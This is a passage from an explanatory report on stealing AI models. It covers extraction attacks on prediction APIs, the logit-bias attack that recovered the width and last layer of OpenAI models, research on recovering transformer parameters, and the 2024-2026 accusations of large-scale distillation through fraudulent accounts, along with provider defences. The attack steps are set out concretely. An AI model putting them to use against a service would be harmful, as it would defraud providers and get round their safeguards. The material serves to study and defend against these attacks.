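Rounding the scores is a less drastic option. Amazon returned 16 significant digits in 2016, far more than most customers could use, while BigML returned five decimal places. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded class probabilities to four or five decimals, equation-solving attacks worked as well as before. At two or three decimals the attacks got worse but still did far better than attacks using labels alone. Rounding protected several decision trees better, because at three or four decimals different outcomes had the same score. It also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. For example, a lender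 that ranks applicants by risk cannot tell 0.912 from 0.914 when both are rounded to 0.91.

Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that no one person's record has much effect on the result, but it does not prevent customers from recovering the model's weights. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This method protects everyone's records perfectly, but a customer can easily recover the weights.

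### Commercial services from 2020 to 2023

By the early 2020s the big providers were selling predictions from much larger neural networks. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined whether these services had become harder to copy. They studied Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++ on two tasks, recognising facial expressions and judging whether text was positive or negative. They trained their own networks on the services' answers rather than trying to solve for the parameters.

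On facial expressions, their copies gave the same answer as the original for 63 to 85 per cent of test images. For most of the image collections, this took between about 3,000 and 27,000 queries. On film and restaurant reviews, agreement was 84 to 92 per cent. These figures are well below the perfect agreement of 2016, but the comparison makes the providers look better protected than they were, because the 2016 targets, unlike these, were simple enough to solve exactly.

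Liang and colleagues found little sign of deliberate protection, although Google's facial expression service returned one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a number. To test whether this helped, they coarsened the scores from Amazon and Face++ similarly. Agreement with Amazon's model fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Agreement with Face++ rose slightly on two image collections and fell slightly on the other two. An attacker imitating a model rather than solving for its weights has little use for the extra digits.

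Liang and colleagues also examined an archive of 1.76 million queries made to commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Copies of Microsoft's model became more faithful, by almost six points on one image collection between 2020 and 2021. Microsoft's own accuracy on those images rose too, so they attributed the change to an update of the model. Copies of Amazon's text model became slightly less faithful, but the difference was not statistically significant. They saw no clear trend and tended to believe that most of the services had no specific defences.

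The evidence for this is indirect. The archive recorded only the highest score in each answer, so Liang and colleagues had to assume the others, and outsiders cannot see which defences a company uses. Still, seven years after the first demonstrations, a customer with a modest budget could make a fairly good imitation of a leading company's model, and the companies had apparently done little to prevent it.

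### The last layer of OpenAI's models

Exact recovery had meanwhile not progressed beyond small networks. The known methods worked by sending a network slightly different numbers and observing how the output changed, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models are also far larger, contain components that the methods could not handle, and return outputs with fewer digits.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got around this by starting at the output end. Just before its last layer, a language model has reduced everything it has read to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies that list by a fixed grid of weights, W, to produce the logits, one per token:

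logits = W · (hidden state)

The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the largest of the original LLaMA models it has 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Anyone who collects enough complete sets of logits from a language model can work out the width of its last layer's input, which is usually the width of the model as a whole. LLaMA's 32,000 logits, for example, can vary in only 8,192 independent ways, and that number is the width. Someone could similarly count the dimmers controlling a hundred lamps by watching only the lamps. If there are three dimmers and each lamp responds to each dimmer in a fixed proportion, then after three sufficiently different patterns of light, every new pattern is a mixture of the earlier ones.

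An outsider who collects a language model's logits over many queries can recover W, the matrix that maps the final hidden state to logits, but only up to an invertible linear transformation of the hidden state. Matrices that differ only by such a transformation can produce the same logits, so the outsider can't tell which one the model uses.

Carlini and colleagues first tested the idea on six open models whose widths are public. Five of their answers were right or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of the designed width of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

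OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not a complete set of logits. It also offered a setting called logit bias, which let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining the two features, the team could recover the complete set. With OpenAI's permission, the team tried the method on five models that the company was selling on 1 January 2024.

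| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The team recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage. For the other models, it recovered only the width, to keep the weights secure. The team then deleted the data. Even the cheap results took millions of queries, which cost little because each was only a few tokens long.

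The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, W has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the total; in the 7-billion-parameter version, the share is nearer 2 per cent. The attack probably recovered a larger share of the narrower ada and babbage, but they were also OpenAI's small, cheap models.

A language model can't run on its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. The width was arguably the more interesting find, because it is a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI no longer published. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of its gpt-3.5-turbo models, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had found the same weakness independently. They estimated a width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo,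 for less than $1,000.

Finlayson and colleagues also pointed out that the leak can benefit customers. The pattern in the logits differs from model to model, so a customer can use it to identify which model produced an output and to detect certain kinds of update. A hospital could check on its provider this way, but not if the provider closed the leak.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

The team described the aftermath in a post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The team had thought of the method in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. In December it notified every vulnerable service it knew of. Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024.

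Both companies limited customers' ability to use logit bias and log probabilities in the same query. Anthropic's models were not exposed because it had never offered logit bias. The restriction makes the attack more expensive but still possible, since Carlini and colleagues had also developed slower versions that need no log probabilities. They estimated that these cost about ten times as much, which would raise the cost of extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 from $8,000 to roughly $80,000.

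In March 2024, OpenAI began returning token probabilities from before any bias was applied, which removed a feature some honest customers relied on. Suppose a clinic wants a model to choose among forty one-word diagnoses and report the probability of each. The interface listed only the top few tokens, but the clinic could previously use a bias to move other diagnoses into that list. After the change, it could see probabilities only for diagnoses that were already among the top few.

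Removing logit bias altogether would have been simpler but would have disrupted more users. Developers use it to force answers into a required format, and researchers use it to imitate the effects of further training. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses and still stop the attack.

Their other suggestions involve similar trade-offs. Adding enough random noise to the logits would work, but it could make the model less useful. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) develops a version of this in which the provider disturbs the logits as watermarking does to mark text as machine-made. A provider could also limit how many biased queries customers may send about any one prompt. But an attacker can open many accounts, so the provider would have to pool everyone's query records, which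 creates a privacy risk. Looking for suspicious patterns has the same drawback, and it is impossible if private inference hides the queries from the provider.

The easiest defense is to add meaningless extra dimensions to the last layer, small enough not to affect the answers, so that the model looks wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. Customers would not notice the change, but it protects little besides the width.

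It is hard to say how well these defences work in practice. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, covering many threats besides copying. They found that researchers test defences on real commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks. This is presumably partly because anyone with an account can try an attack, but only the provider can install most defences.

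### Parameter recovery in 2025 and 2026

No published method recovers a whole modern language model from its answers. Recent work on commercial models has recovered only parameters near the output, while work that recovers deeper layers uses small artificial models under conditions no paying customer has.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a way to calculate a model's output-layer parameters from its log probabilities, but not the parameters of the layers beneath. Computers store numbers in formats that differ in precision, and the format leaves traces in the log probabilities. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that 20 log probabilities from a single query are enough to identify the format. By this test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format for their logits, and the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less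 precise one called BF16. The test reveals no weights, but it shows that even a restricted interface can expose engineering choices that the provider never announced.

Language models stack dozens of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets tokens draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward part much like the simple layers of older networks. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how to recover the weights of the attention part by querying the model. They describe their setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. In August 2026, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extended the theory to attention with several parallel parts and to a one-layer transformer.

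The most complete result so far is Zheng, Chen and Dong's *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, dated 3 December 2026. They recovered an entire block, including both its parts and the steps that connect them, at sizes up to 1.05 million parameters. At the largest size, they needed about one query for every two to four parameters. With the most exact number format, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about two parts in a quadrillion. With BF16, the difference was up to 0.8 per cent, which is still close for a single block, but errors might build up over dozens of blocks.

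The method requires much more access than a commercial service gives its customers. The attacker must know the block's architecture, feed it any numbers in place of tokens, and see its full numerical output. A customer of a commercial service types words, which pass through every block in turn, and receives text with at most a few log probabilities. The block that Zheng and colleagues attacked also had no way to track word order. They cite work from November 2026 by Lin and colleagues that recovers models with several layers and does handle word order. But those models are also small and synthetic, and the attacker sees even more of the output, calculated with far more digits than commercial systems use.

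Scale is another obstacle. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model is nearly 400,000 times as large as the biggest block that Zheng and colleagues recovered. At their best rate, about one query for every four parameters, recovering it would take about 100 billion queries, and nobody has shown that the method works anywhere near that size. Asked in 2024 whether their own attack could be extended to recover a whole model, Carlini and colleagues answered "Probably not", because it depends on a property that a single non-linear step destroys. The 2026 work gets past non-linear steps, but only by giving the attacker inputs and outputs that hosted services do not provide. A competitor who wants a similar product could more easily train a model on the service's answers.

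## Copying behaviour through answers: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Black Forest Labs, for example, made smaller versions of its premium image generator this way and published their weights (CNAS, 2026). OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. The technique also works on a competitor's model, and in 2026 American companies and the US government accused a series of Chinese firms of doing this on an industrial scale.

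### How a student learns from answers

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. Given a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

where each p is the probability that the student gave to the token that actually came next. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.1, the token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. The calculation is the same whoever wrote the answer, so a student that trains on a stronger model's answers learns to answer like the stronger model.

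The student can also learn without seeing the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher answers "yes" to a borderline question 70 per cent of the time, a single answer reveals little about that rate, but about 700 of 1,000 answers will be "yes". The student minimises its loss on those answers by assigning "yes" a probability of about 0.7. Limits on log probabilities therefore do little to prevent distillation, although they make it harder to recover a model's parameters.

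A copier can also use the teacher model to set and score tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the copier's own model attempts each task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for use in reinforcement learning.

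The student learns only what the copier's questions cover. A copier who collects answers about software will see few refusals to help with weapons, so the student has few refusals to imitate. Anthropic gives the loss of such safeguards as a main reason to worry about distillation. But the copier can train the student to refuse, so the loss is partly the copier's choice. Anthropic's later *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) words the concern more carefully, saying that companies have "in practice" released distilled models without comparable safeguards.

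### Why providers hide the reasoning

The final answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning trace behind it can run to thousands of tokens, including the model's mistakes and how it detected them. A student model trained only on the number has to learn how to reach it without those steps.

In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a student model may need few traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini. The training took less than half an hour on 16 chips and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. Google still showed Gemini's traces to users at the time, but soon hid them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects,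 gives fear of distillation as the likely reason.

OpenAI tested the value of reasoning traces and published the results in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, using exact reasoning traces for some and high-level summaries for others, with a little reinforcement learning. The students trained on exact traces did better. OpenAI was concerned that a copied trace could pass on a dangerous ability, because skill at defending computers is also useful for attacking them.

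Anthropic ran a similar comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. 许 reports the scores in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the problems, and one trained on summarised traces solved 71.8 per cent, or 43 fewer problems.

The gap supports hiding the traces, but a student trained on summaries, which Anthropic lets customers see, still solved 359 of the 500 problems. How much of that score came from Claude depends on how well the student did before the training. Both companies also had perfect access to their own models' traces, which a copier would not have.

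In 2026 outsiders managed to expose some of the reasoning that providers had meant to hide, and the providers changed their systems in response.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the firms allegedly went through resellers that controlled large numbers of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

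In June, Anthropic wrote to US Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about a campaign by people linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a much higher figure for Alibaba.

| Accused firm | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Date of the accusation |
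|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap by five weeks, so their exchange totals cannot be added together. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second about 1.6 million. Either the traffic grew quickly after early June or Anthropic later attributed more of it to Alibaba.

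The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that, at the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 850 per account, or one every hundred seconds around the clock, which is more than a person would type but might be sent by a program. A coding agent can send a hundred requests while working on one task, so the number of exchanges overstates the number of separate questions.

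In September, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on its replies. If so, people who thought they were writing to one company's chatbot had their messages processed by another company's model in another country. Real conversations are useful to a copier because they cover what users actually ask.

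### How Anthropic named the firms

Anthropic said in February that it had "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on comparisons of IP addresses, request metadata and the computers involved. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same people on their own services.

Anthropic said that accounts in the DeepSeek campaign sent the same patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and that it traced request data to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In the Moonshot campaign, request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

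Anthropic did not publish the addresses, the account records or a sample of the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Publishing such material would show the accused firms how Anthropic had found them and might expose bystanders, which are good reasons to withhold it. But readers then have to rely on a company that competes with the firms it accuses. Anthropic also used the accusations to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported.

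Some of the evidence has innocent explanations. Many honest customers switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and a laboratory's employees may be using a coding assistant for ordinary work rather than collecting training data. Resellers also make distillation harder to identify. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Separating the two takes judgement, and Anthropic did not say how many of its 16 million exchanges were borderline.

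According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Two companies with separate records have therefore accused DeepSeek of the same conduct, which is stronger evidence than either accusation alone, although both companies have the same commercial interest.

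### OpenAI's September account

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, reported a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the campaign's pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or reached any stored conversations.

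Sixteen thousand prompts is a small number compared with the figures for Alibaba, but reasoning traces are more valuable than ordinary answers, and Muennighoff's student models needed only a thousand. The users averaged four prompts each over two days, so none of these accounts would have stood out by volume. OpenAI must have recognised them by the content of their prompts or by features the accounts shared.

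OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It was unsure whether the rest was related, so not all 15,000 users can be attributed to Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". It disclosed less than Anthropic did in February, when Anthropic at least described the kinds of evidence it had used. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its story included no reply.

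### The US government's advisory

The White House had made the accusation official in April, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

The US government's most detailed statement is a joint advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of these firms' development rather than a supplement to it.

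For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models involved and the skills the firms wanted, but do not explain how they traced the requests. The agencies may have used their own intelligence or repeated what the American developers told them, so it is hard to say how much the advisory adds to the developers' own accounts.

Some of the agencies' dates are wrong. They write that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling other models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", and they list GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives a test result for it from that month. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August too. "Mid-2025" could arguably include August, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until 29 September.

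The larger problem is that DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. None of the listed Claude models can therefore have helped train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, including with V3.2 in December, and the agencies may have meant those versions. If so, the charge could be true, but it would not explain how DeepSeek made R1, which startled the American industry in January.

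The agencies' lists contain similar oddities. They name Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which nobody needs a fraudulent account to use, because OpenAI released its weights for free under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

These mistakes suggest that somebody merged lists from several periods without checking them against release dates, which is a reason to trust the advisory's general claim more than its details. They don't show that the campaigns never happened.

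### What the accused have said

OpenAI had made an earlier version of this charge after R1 appeared, accusing DeepSeek of getting around its restrictions to take reasoning traces, according to Interconnects. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged training the underlying model on web pages, which by then contained plenty of text written by other companies' AI. Their reply covers R1, not the traffic that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

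Fudan University (2026), a state university in Shanghai, published a broader response in May. It refers to "so-called" adversarial distillation and describes distillation as a "widely accepted industry technique" that American laboratories have recast as intellectual property theft and a threat to national security. The response disputes what to call the conduct but does not settle whether the firms used fraudulent accounts, the part of the accusation that no one defends as normal practice.

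### How much the copying helped

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central. But scale shows only how much data the firms took, and a large amount of data can still make little difference to a model.

The amounts are small compared with those used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast quantity of text. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, so distilled answers could not have replaced pretraining.

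Later training uses far less data, and a teacher's answers can matter a lot there. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes collecting about 800,000 examples for one such stage, then using them to train smaller models, a form of authorised distillation. One 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the mathematics competition that Muennighoff used. The same starting model reached 47 per cent when DeepSeek gave it extensive reinforcement learning instead. For a model of that size, distillation from a stronger model took less computation and produced better results than reinforcement learning alone.

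By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are a modest but useful quantity, and MiniMax's 13 million are a very large one. The value of the exchanges also depends on their content. A hundred thousand traces on hard programming problems could noticeably improve a model, but the same number of requests to tidy up an employee's code might never enter a training set. The agencies themselves report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.

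A proper test of distillation's effect would train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Only the accused firms could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic claimed in February that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. This is plausible for skills such as coding, which the campaigns targeted. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of the firms' strategy, goes beyond the evidence they have published.

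The agencies' claim about cost is better supported. They argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had already stated in its own report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore not comparable with an American company's total spending, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

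Whether Chinese firms owe their progress to copying matters for policy because Anthropic defends export controls by arguing that they do. If so, their progress does not prove that they can manage without American chips. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. That holds for a campaign like the one it attributes to Alibaba, but it is less convincing for a small set of valuable traces, which a student model can learn from in an afternoon on a few rented machines.

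### What the providers have done about it

Account checks are the first defence. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. OpenAI banned the accounts it had identified in July, strengthened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. The three agencies recommend looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start.

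Checks on individual accounts miss campaigns that spread their requests across many accounts, so providers also use classifiers, which are programs that separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones. The two are hard to tell apart because each of the common methods for drawing out a model's reasoning also has harmless uses, as *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains in a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies. A teacher, for example, may ask for a worked solution much as a copier would. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. All of these checks require the provider to read its customers' queries, which it could not do if private inference encrypted them.

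According to 许, Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. Even at that rate, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when attempts are rare. Suppose that 1,000 in every million requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 900 of them. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,000, it will block 999 honest requests. If attempts are ten times as common, about nine in ten blocked requests will be extraction attempts.

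False alarms now also cost customers money. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, including legitimate requests blocked by mistake. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for copiers, and accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face lower usage limits.

Providers have also restricted what customers can do with the hidden reasoning. New accounts on Anthropic's interface can no longer edit the conversation history when they use certain recent models, so some developers have had to rewrite their software. If a customer edits a message, OpenAI's interface discards the reasoning that follows it.

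O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent works on a long task alone, mistakes often show first in its reasoning, and a customer who cannot read it may notice only after the agent has deleted something important. He accepts that the reasoning is not always reliable. A summary helps, but the customer has to trust that it includes the worrying parts.

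Altering the answers is more controversial. The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the data less valuable to them. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. If a company mistakes a clinic for a copier, the clinic could receive a subtly worse summary of a patient's notes without knowing it, whereas a blocked request would at least show that something had gone wrong. Copiers may be more likely than clinics to notice altered answers, because the agencies report that Chinese firms already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

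Companies have begun to share what they find, because a campaign spread over several providers may look insignificant to each. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and OpenAI shared information about the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing helps catch repeat offenders, but if one company wrongly suspects a customer, that customer could have trouble with the others too, and few customers would know whom to ask.

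### The two headline figures

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that, on "early evidence", its new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic's more exact statement that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", which does not cover ordinary answers. The count can also include only the distillers that Anthropic has noticed, so it would fall if a distiller learned to avoid detection, even if the copying continued.

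OpenAI's figure comes from a test in which its staff tried to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts. O'Shei reports that they succeeded in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, the 16,000 prompts of late July would have produced about 8,600 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. Real copiers may do better or worse than OpenAI's testers, and they will try methods the testers did not think of.

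The two figures measure different things, so they do not show which company is better protected. Anthropic's figure is the amount of reasoning taken in real traffic, where copiers might also have given up or gone elsewhere, while OpenAI's is how often an attempt works under controlled conditions. Neither measures the quality of the resulting student models, which a provider worried about competition would most want to know.

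Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and reportedly gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. Anthropic admits that this gives the industry an incentive to do nothing, since distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive. It also warns that copiers will move to whichever strong model has the weakest protection. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is openly pessimistic in its title.

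### Is it theft?

Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", as Fortune (2026) reported, so its complaint is about distillation without permission. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. The alleged campaigns also involved false identities and deliberate evasion of Anthropic's ban on sales to China. Whatever the conduct is called, a customer who lies to get an account and breaks the contract has done something wrong.

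"Theft" describes distillation less well, because the provider still has its model and the copier usually paid for the answers. OpenAI's terms assign the rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it. Copyright is unlikely to help the provider, because a model rather than a person wrote the text. The trade secret ruling in *Compulife v. Newman*, about insurance quotes that a bot collected in bulk, may give a provider its best legal argument.

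The companies that complain of distillation also trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about half a million books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The *New York Times* has been suing OpenAI since 2023 for training on its articles. Many writers find these companies' complaints about unauthorised copying hypocritical.

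The charge of hypocrisy has force, but the court's reasoning in the Anthropic case supports arguments on both sides. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the author's consent, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A Chinese firm could argue that it may learn from answers it has bought, just as Anthropic may learn from a book it has bought. Anthropic could reply that the firm got its answers through fraud, which is closer to building the pirate library. A customer has also agreed to the provider's terms, whereas the buyer of a book has usually promised its author nothing. Hypocrisy does not decide whether distillation is harmful, because if copied models do make attacks on computer systems easier, that harm does not depend on how Anthropic obtained its books.

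American policy has moved faster than the courts. By May 2026, according to Fudan University, related bills were advancing in both the Senate and the House, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating their response through the Frontier Model Forum. The April memo and the September advisory set out the government's position, but neither creates an offence or a penalty. In their summary, the agencies describe the firms as violating terms of use, which are private contracts that the companies that set them must enforce themselves.

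Suing a Chinese firm over a contract that a reseller accepted under a false name would be slow, and a judgment would be hard to collect. New legislation could instead let the government act against the firm directly, for example by restricting its access to American technology. Officials would have to show that they had identified the right firm, and evidence that justifies closing an account might not be enough for that. Lawmakers would also have to define the offence narrowly, because a ban on learning from another model's answers would apply to many American developers who do this.

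## How two-party private inference works: the Delphi protocol

Private inference gives the client a model's answer without revealing the query to the server or the weights to the client. In the two-party form, the client's computer and the provider's server compute the answer by exchanging disguised numbers, without a third party.

*Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that has trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal images. The hospital wants to sell the network's predictions to other clinics without handing over the weights. The clinics may not want to send their patients' images, and the hospital may not want to receive them, since it could be liable if they leaked.

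Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built the Delphi protocol for this situation (*Delphi*, 2020). Later protocols are faster, but many of them use the same ideas.

### The privacy promise

Cryptographers define privacy by comparison with an imaginary trusted go-between. The clinic gives its picture to the go-between, and the hospital gives its weights. The go-between runs the network, tells only the clinic the answer, and forgets everything. A protocol is private if neither party learns more from it than it would have learned from the go-between, apart from details the designers state openly.

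To prove this, the designers show that a program could forge the messages a party receives using only what that party is entitled to know. If nobody can feasibly tell the forgeries from the real messages, the party learns nothing new from the real ones. The clinic, for example, could have forged the hospital's messages from its own picture and the answer, so the real messages give it no further information about the weights. The proof therefore covers every feasible way of analysing the messages, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

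The openly stated details usually concern the architecture. Gazelle hides the weights and even which layers are convolutional (a type of layer that slides small filters across an image), but it reveals the number and size of the layers. The server also learns the size of the client's image. Padding the network with dummy neurons would hide the exact layer sizes but make inference slower. Revealing the architecture hardly matters for a hospital with a standard network design, but it would expose information that a company like OpenAI, which stopped publishing the architecture of its models in 2023, wants to keep secret.

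The promise also depends on how the parties behave. Delphi and Gazelle assume that both are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from every message. This covers an employee who reads the server's logs, but not one who rewrites its software. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems for running transformers privately in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, and found that 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four guard against parties that cheat.

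### Encrypting, sharing and garbling

Delphi combines three older techniques, each suited to a different part of the job.

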